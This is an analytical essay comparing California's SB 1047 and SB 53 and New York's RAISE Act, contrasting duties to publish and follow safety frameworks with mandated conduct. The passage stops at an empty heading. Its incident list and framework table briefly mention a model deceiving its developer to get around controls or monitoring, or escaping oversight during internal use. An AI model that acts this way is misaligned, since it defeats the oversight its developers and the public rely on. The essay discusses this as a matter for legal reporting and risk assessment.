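# Transparency-Only AI Safety Laws and Laws That Mandate Safety Conduct

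## What the two kinds of law ask of a developer

Transparency-only AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Each company largely decides what its rules contain. Other laws and proposals specify the conduct themselves, for instance by banning the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set safety duties directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert working group, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) recounts. A year later the state enacted SB 53 (2025), whose core is a duty to publish.

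The dispute is over whether writing its own standard constrains a company that is willing to write a weak one, and whether public scrutiny and liability for broken promises change what companies do.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Newsom's working group, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can underlie many different products. Statutes need a definition that is easier to measure, so California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It reserves most of its duties for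 those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's law defines that risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Anthropic's framework is called a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called a Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish a framework, and a year later twelve companies had published one.

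Most frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. The developer first names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A common example is the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer then tests new models against the threshold, using question sets, simulated tasks and red teams (people who try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model). If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add a safeguard, which may be tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), filters on requests and answers, or live monitoring of users. Finally, someone, typically a senior executive, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then releases the model, holds it back or stops work on it.

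These steps all require judgment. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Responses also differ between developers. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level, while Microsoft called for further review and mitigations at its own "high" level.

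### Five duties

A legislature that wants to act on this machinery can impose at least five duties on a developer:

1. To disclose: publish the framework, summaries of the tests on each model, and reports of serious incidents.
2. To follow what it disclosed: do what its own framework promises.
3. To run a risk-management process: look for hazards, assess them, assign responsibility and review the results, whether or not the public sees any of it.
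4. To meet a required level of safety: keep risk below a level that the law sets, by whatever means. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models belongs here. So does a duty of reasonable care, because a court, and not the developer, decides how much care is enough.
5. To use a named safeguard: test by a specified protocol, say, or store model weights under a specified security standard.

Laws labelled "transparency-only" require more than disclosure. California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, cover ten topics in it, and review it every year. Breaking a published promise is therefore unlawful in itself, which it would not be under a pure disclosure rule. The required topics, which range from capability thresholds to internal governance, also create part of a risk-management duty. The duty is only partial because the developer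 must describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards but is free to decide what they are.

California's law lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, examines what share of the material changes a reader could identify from the developer's own account of each revision.

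These laws generally do not set a required level of safety or name a safeguard. Requirements of that kind are substantive mandates, in which the law, not the company, supplies the content. A substantive mandate need not be detailed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to a precise testing protocol. Precise rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create more uncertainty for developers and more work for the regulator. The paper recommends starting mostly with mandatory principles under close outside oversight, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

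### Three types of regulation

Scholars of regulation have older terms for the same choices. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

Prescriptive regulation, also called technology-based regulation, applies to the firm's actions. It requires the firm to use a specified technology or take specified steps. Performance-based regulation applies to the result. It specifies an outcome that the firm must reach or avoid and lets the firm choose the means. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and in most versions it must also carry out the plan. Under US food-safety rules, for example, a meat plant must identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each and monitor them.

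A duty to use a named safeguard is prescriptive, a duty to reach a set level of safety is performance-based, and duties to run a process or follow one's own framework are management-based. Disclosure is harder to classify because its type depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as an "elementary" form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm their firm causes. When the purpose is to inform the public, they treat disclosure as a goal that any of the three types could serve.

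The duty to write a plan is separate from the duty to follow it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to write plans and have a state-authorised planner certify each one, but it kept the plans confidential and did not require firms to follow them. California's AI law does nearly the reverse, requiring developers to publish a plan and comply with it but setting only light requirements for what it contains.

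In their analysis, prescriptive rules suit industries where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, while performance rules suit those where the government can measure results cheaply. Where neither condition holds, management-based rules have the strongest case, because firms know far more than the regulator does about their own hazards. Frontier AI seems to fit this last description, though not perfectly, since the few leading developers build broadly similar systems. But their methods change within months, and nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened.

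Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, reach the same conclusion for AI in general. They give the example of a ban on using racial variables, which will not stop discrimination if a model can pick up the same information from zip codes. They accept performance tests in some cases, since an AI-assisted braking system can reasonably be held to the same test as any other brakes. But they argue that general-purpose models have too many uses for one uniform test.

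But Coglianese and Lazer warn that if a regulator cannot evaluate the planning, firms will probably carry out the plans that minimise their own costs. They find the word "appropriate" a particular problem, because neither the firm nor the inspector might know what an appropriate procedure is.

### Two developers and one model

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that word. Developer A writes in its framework that it will halt a model's release if tests show the model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and will resume only after outside testers have failed to break the model's safeguards. Developer B writes that in the same situation it will "consider appropriate measures".

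Suppose the two companies train identical models. Both run the tests, and both models exceed the threshold. Each company publishes its results honestly, holds a meeting about them, and releases its model behind a filter that outside testers have already broken.

| Duty in the law | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose the framework and test results | No breach | No breach |
| Follow the published framework | Breach: it promised to halt | No breach: it considered measures |
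| Run a risk-management process | Probably no breach: it has a definite plan and ran its tests | No breach if any plan will do; breach if the law demands a definite response to each threshold |
| Meet a required level of safety | Breach, if the risk exceeds the legal level | Breach, on the same condition |
| Use a named safeguard | Breach, if the release lacks that safeguard | Breach, on the same condition |

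Under a duty to publish safety policies and follow them, only A has broken the law, because it promised more than B, although both companies pose the same danger to the public. The easiest way for A to comply next year is to copy B's wording.

Substantive mandates treat the two companies alike, but the last row of the table shows why legislators who favor such mandates should be careful. If a mandate required encryption of the model's weights, both companies might comply in full and still put the same dangerous model on the market.

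Developer B is a realistic example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their commitments to pause. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Still, a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so all of them could have used firmer wording.

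The example also shows the difference between two checks an outside reviewer might carry out. A consistency check tests whether a developer did what its framework says. An adequacy check tests whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. Developer A fails the consistency check, though its framework might well pass the adequacy check. Developer B follows its framework, so a regulator with power to check only consistency would have to clear it even though the framework is worthless.

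Vague wording makes even the consistency check hard, because the reviewer has to interpret the promise before testing it. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent, such as a quarterly review of the developer's assumptions about threats. This helps with promises like A's, but for promises like B's it might produce only a calendar entry and meeting minutes.

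Checking adequacy poses a different problem, because somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining that level in terms an outsider could verify. Companies that invite outside reviewers may also limit what those reviewers assess. The version of Anthropic's commitment that they scored provided for regular outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

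### Why the floor matters

The floor of a law is the least careful conduct it permits. For many social harms, average conduct matters more than the floor. If most factories cut their emissions, the air improves even if one does not. For catastrophic misuse of AI, the floor matters more, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, however careful every other developer is.

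Some made-up numbers give a sense of the scale. Suppose that four developers each run a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, that a fifth runs a 5% chance, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 5.4%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total falls to 5.2%. If the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 2.9%. A law that makes good developers slightly better and leaves the worst one alone has done very little in this situation. (The argument weakens if the careless developer is also far behind technically, since its models can then do less damage.)

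Low standards can also spread, because several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company lowers its standard under that kind of rule, the baseline for the others drops too. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that a developer whose thresholds stay fixed could lose ground to competitors that go ahead with weaker safeguards.

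Like Coglianese and Crum, supporters of letting developers write their own frameworks argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, so the law should require developers to manage their own risks vigilantly. Disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reports would let others check the results, an approach Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". These measures would also provide evidence for better rules later.

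Supporters of substantive mandates assume, as Schuett and colleagues do, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They infer that a company free to write its own standard can write one that places no burden on it, and they argue that only a duty whose content the law sets will bind developer B.

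## California: from a duty of care to a duty to publish and follow

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Both bills apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require a developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document with redactions, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general use a weak document as evidence that the developer had broken the law, while a developer mostly complies with SB 53 by publishing its document and following it, even if the document is weak.

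### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in late August. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and expensive modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", mainly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harm also included crimes on the same scale committed by a model acting with little human oversight.

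The central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the familiar standard of negligence law. The full text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), lists four considerations for judging a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework
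- how faithfully it followed that protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risk

None of the four factors was conclusive, so Developer B, the hypothetical company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures", could not have won its case by proving that it had considered some. The attorney general could have asked the court to compare B's protocol with Developer A's.

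The comparison with peers gives a court little guidance if every developer writes a vague protocol. The first and last considerations don't depend on peers, but a judge would have had few settled standards to apply in such a young industry.

SB 1047 also set requirements for the content of the protocol. The protocol had to be adequate, meaning that the protections it specified would satisfy the duty of care if the developer carried them out. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed them. B's wording meets neither standard.

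Before training, a developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It could not release the model, or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

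From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The audit would have covered all of these duties, including the duty of care, so the auditor would have had to check more than whether the company followed its own protocol. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

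A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. It would have included one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Subject to the board's approval, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model, written binding rules for auditors and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. That guidance might eventually have given courts the standards they lacked.

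The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. These fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations by a developer, the attorney general would have relied mainly on court orders and damages.

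### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, applying the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in high-risk settings, critical decisions or work with sensitive data.

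In his third complaint, he asked for rules that were informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and that could keep pace with the technology. But he agreed with Wiener that California must act before a major catastrophe, called for enforceable consequences for bad actors, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

The objection about use is weak for catastrophic misuse, because a general-purpose model that can help someone build a weapon can do so from an ordinary chat window, whatever other customers use it for. The objection about pace has more force, although the bill provided for annual updates to its thresholds. The objection about scope applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for most of its duties, so it excludes even more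 small developers. SB 53 also dropped the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement, although Newsom's message had not specifically criticised them.

Politics probably explains some of this. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 industry opponents had pressed for the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release because catastrophic threats from AI might emerge quickly.

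### "Trust but verify"

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its report in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill but argued for starting with rules that generate evidence.

The argument begins with how little developers tell outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major developers' openness, which gave average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about measures to reduce them. With so little information, a legislature cannot easily tell whether developers already keep risk low or, if they don't, which mandate would help. Rules that reveal this information would let the state judge whether it needs to intervene further.

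The working group counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, so California would not have to wait for people to get hurt before acting. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. It also found that evidence of weapons-related risk had grown since the veto. Supporters of substantive mandates could fairly reply that some of the evidence Newsom wanted was already available.

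The working group also did not think that disclosure would be enough. Its main example is the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent has to check what companies claim, so they recommend third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. The "verify" half of the slogan therefore depends on people outside the company's control, and SB 53 lost several of its provisions for them before it reached the governor.

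### How the text of SB 53 changed

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes a bill that was already much lighter than SB 1047 but stricter than the final law. The bill required developers to describe their testing procedures, mitigations and security "in specific detail". If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. It also had to disclose how much access outside testers received and what limits it placed on them. The committee's amendments added annual third-party audits from 2030, which would have checked whether developers followed their protocols.

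Most of this was gone by September. The final law requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic. Late amendments also removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to publish assessments of the risk from internal use, but the final law instead requires them to send the state confidential summaries.

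Some changes strengthened the bill. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50. Under the version summarized by the committee in July, developers had to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The final text adds the words "comply with", and its penalty clause specifically covers a developer that breaks its own framework.

The bill's supporters included Anthropic, which told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". That phrase fits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but it fits the bill's central duty of reasonable care less well. Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Tran (2025) reports in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, while some prominent opponents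 of SB 1047, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised the new bill as more balanced. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states. It took effect in January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must both "implement" its published framework and "comply with" it. The two requirements overlap, but together they mean that a developer cannot satisfy the law by publishing a framework and not following it.

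The 30-day rule for revisions doesn't require the developer's justification to be good, the new version to be as strict as the old one, or anyone to approve the change. It also doesn't specify when a change takes effect. Suppose a developer finds that its next model has crossed a threshold at which its framework requires a halt. Read literally, the rule would let the developer rewrite the threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the rewrite four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with the published version until a new one replaces it.

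Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report.

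Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

**Misleading statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim remains unlawful. The exemption matters a great deal when a framework is vague, because a developer can often argue that it was reasonable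 to read an ambiguous promise in its own favour.

Developers often use a powerful model internally before releasing it, and it can do harm there too. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A developer that carries out no assessment seems to have nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it approaches this risk. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

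**Incidents.** Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
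- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under this clause to report the theft until the copy had led to an injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This gap is surprising in a law meant to generate evidence, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes and regulators would learn more from them.

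The public will see even less than the state does. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's. Tran presents this as a general bridge between state and federal oversight, but the clause applies only to incident reporting.

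AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though members of the public can report breaches to the attorney general.

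For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading companies it is far less. The law does not define a single violation, so the total fine depends heavily on whether a court would count, say, each week of non-compliance or each affected model separately. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so, because its penalty clause applies only to large developers.

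SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. It allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody is hurt and no threat is imminent, whereas SB 1047 reserved its fines on developers for more serious violations.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly committee that even a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, but the legislature did not agree.

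### The whistleblower clause

With no audits and no dedicated regulator, the state will learn of many breaches only if someone inside the company reports them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists are not among the recipients the act lists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

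The enforcement terms favour employees. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can sue on their own behalf, and a court can award them legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

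The controversy over whistleblower protection is mostly about who qualifies. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The July draft of SB 53 also covered employees generally, and gave some protection to outside organisations that helped a developer assess risk. In early September, amendments limited the new protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly committee noted that this removed protection for outside red-teamers and auditors.

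Several early supporters objected to the narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the change was "concerning" and threatened transparency in a barely regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause damage on the required scale.

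Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He told the newspaper that wider coverage would have let more people use the protections unfairly against companies, and that developers had real concerns about their trade secrets. Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may not be illegal. Asked about the late amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details.

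A covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. The same employee may report any violation of the act, however small. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits which employees are covered, but not what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it went further than its interviewees and reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they accurately predict a catastrophe.

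Other employees also keep more protection than the criticism suggests. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 states that this includes employees outside the covered group who report violations of the act. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, a developer that ignored its own safety policy before 2026 might have broken no law. Doing so now violates SB 53, so an ordinary engineer who reports it has legal protection.

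Employees are least protected at companies with the weakest frameworks. At Developer A, any employee who sees the company skip a promised halt can report a violation. Developer B promised nothing definite, so its employees usually have no violation to report. An engineer there who thinks a release is reckless is protected under the new clause only if her job involves managing critical risks and she can tie the danger to a catastrophe as the law defines it.

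### Writing a weak framework under SB 53

The table below illustrates how little Developer B might write on each of the ten topics and still comply. The lax wording is made up, and no court has ruled on anything like it.

| Topic | Lax wording that seems to satisfy the text | What the text still forces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of outside standards and best practices | "We review published standards and adopt those we find useful." | Almost nothing |
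| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "We act if a model can design and release a pandemic virus unaided." | Some threshold linked to catastrophic risk, at any height |
| Mitigations | "We apply the mitigations we judge appropriate to our results." | A stated connection between tests and safeguards |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | "A senior executive reviews the assessments." | A review, with no required outcome |
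| Outside assessors | "We may consult external experts." | Nothing in the framework, but each model's report must disclose the extent of their involvement |
| Updating the framework | "We update it when we consider this necessary." | The developer's own test for when a modified model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased weights | "We use access controls and monitoring." | A true account of some real practices |
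| Responding to incidents | "A response team investigates." | Little, though the law separately sets reporting deadlines |
| Internal governance | "Our safety committee oversees these processes." | Some assignment of responsibility |
| Risk from internal use | "We periodically assess internal use." | Some attention to models that evade oversight |

Four of the ten topics require the developer to do something substantive, though it decides how strict to be. It must commit to some threshold, hold some kind of review before release, describe real security practices, and address the risk that a model used inside the company will escape oversight. A developer that had never considered internal use would have to do so. The other six topics require little more than a paragraph each.

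The sixth topic also gives the developer some control over its other duties. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it substantially modifies a model, and its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports.

An attorney general's one promising argument against B is that a page of platitudes contains no protocols, so B has published no framework. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". This argument might work against an empty document, but it would be much harder to use against one that describes a real but weak process. The legislative record also favours the developer. The committee wrote in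 its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

SB 53 also gives developers no legal benefit to offset the risk of breaking a precise promise. Under SB 1047, a precise protocol would have created obligations but also helped the developer show that it had taken reasonable care.

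Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion by rating the law against ten principles for governing AI. It uses a four-level scale, where 0 means absent, 1 vague and 2 partial. The highest rating is a 2, which security, transparency and cooperation receive. Safety gets a 1, mainly because the law never prohibits a release, and accountability gets a 1 because the law requires no independent audit. The analysis says the law requires developers to disclose their intentions but does not require verified compliance. It adds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance. The two zeros, for data stewardship and explainability, deserve less weight, because SB 53 was never meant to regulate training data or make models' reasoning intelligible.

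SB 53 still places some limits on B. B must publish its lax framework under its own name, where customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with A's, and must summarise its test results without misleading anyone. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws intact, so people injured by B's model could still sue for negligence and show the framework to a jury. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty in SB 53, and a negligence suit for damages normally begins only after someone has been hurt.

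## New York and Illinois: a dropped deployment ban and an added audit

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law that banned dangerous releases, and nine months later the state replaced it with one that has no such ban. Both versions target the leading developers and much the same risks, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what changes when a state replaces a substantive mandate with a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois then copied the lighter approach and added an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

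### Three versions of the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which at first closely resembled California's SB 1047. The version before the New York State Legislature in March 2025 combined a ban on dangerous releases with annual independent audits. In June both houses passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which kept the ban but dropped the audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and signed amendments replacing it the following March. The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

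| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to put appropriate safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the framework must contain | Reasonable protections, with requirements an outsider can readily check | Reasonable protections | A detailed description of ten topics |
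| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The audit, the whistleblower clause and the rule about outside checking were already out of the bill when it reached the governor, so her negotiations explain only the changes in the last column. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in the original bill to $10 million in June and then $1 million in the final act.

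The amendments also removed some early warning. The June text gave developers 72 hours to report a theft of model weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but copies SB 53's definition of an incident, so developers must report a theft only once someone has been hurt.

New York gained some requirements in return. The law now expressly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the June text only required it to "implement" one. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send state officials summaries of the risk from internal use.

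### How the ban would have worked

The one-sentence ban prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Deployment included use inside the company, except to develop or test the model or to comply with the law.

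The developer would have first judged for itself whether a model's risk was unreasonable, without needing an official's approval to release it. Its protocol would have had to describe its testing procedure in detail, and it would have had to keep records good enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgment after release, she could have sued, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The court could have fined the company or ordered it to stop. Unlike SB 1047, the June text would have allowed fines before any injury or imminent threat.

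In the earlier example, Developers A and B released identical dangerous models behind a broken filter. Under the June text, the attorney general could have brought the same case against both, using as evidence the test results, the broken filter and whatever cheap precautions each company had skipped. B's promise to "consider appropriate measures" would have been no defence. B's protocol would also have been a problem, because it had to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if carried out.

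Enforcing the ban in time would have been harder. The attorney general could see the protocol almost unredacted on request, but the developer had no duty to send her its test results. She would probably have learned of most bad releases after they happened, and a court can do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. So the ban would have worked mainly by making developers fear a later lawsuit, much as negligence law does.

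### Was "unreasonable" too vague?

The June text never defined the word. SB 1047 had at least listed considerations for a court to weigh, but New York's bill listed none and did not direct any agency to issue guidance.

A developer's lawyers would have found it hard to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 deaths is unreasonable, or only a one-in-ten chance. They would also have had to judge whether a model's benefits to medicine offset its risks, and whether releasing it creates any risk if a competitor already offers a model that is just as dangerous.

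The text gave a partial answer for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. Such harm counted against the developer only if all of these were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it

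These tests resemble ordinary injury law, and they would have protected developers from liability for freak misuse. They might also have seriously weakened the ban, because a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening is not a probable consequence. The March version had a much looser test, which required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

Hochul made the vagueness objection herself in her signing memorandum, where she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in a law firm's commentary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her objection was to the whole bill, but it applies most strongly to the ban. A careful developer could not have been sure in advance that it was complying, and might have held back a model that a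 court would have cleared.

Surgeons and car makers are also held to reasonableness standards. Under the dropped deployment ban, a developer with serious tests and working safeguards would have had a decent defence. But courts have decided many cases about surgeons and none about the release of a frontier model, so the first few developers in court would have faced most of the uncertainty.

Vagueness is also an odd reason to delete a standard, because the legislature could have listed factors, as SB 1047 did, or let an agency fill in the details over time, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend. The same amendments that removed the standard created an agency that could have done this.

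### Hochul's other reasons

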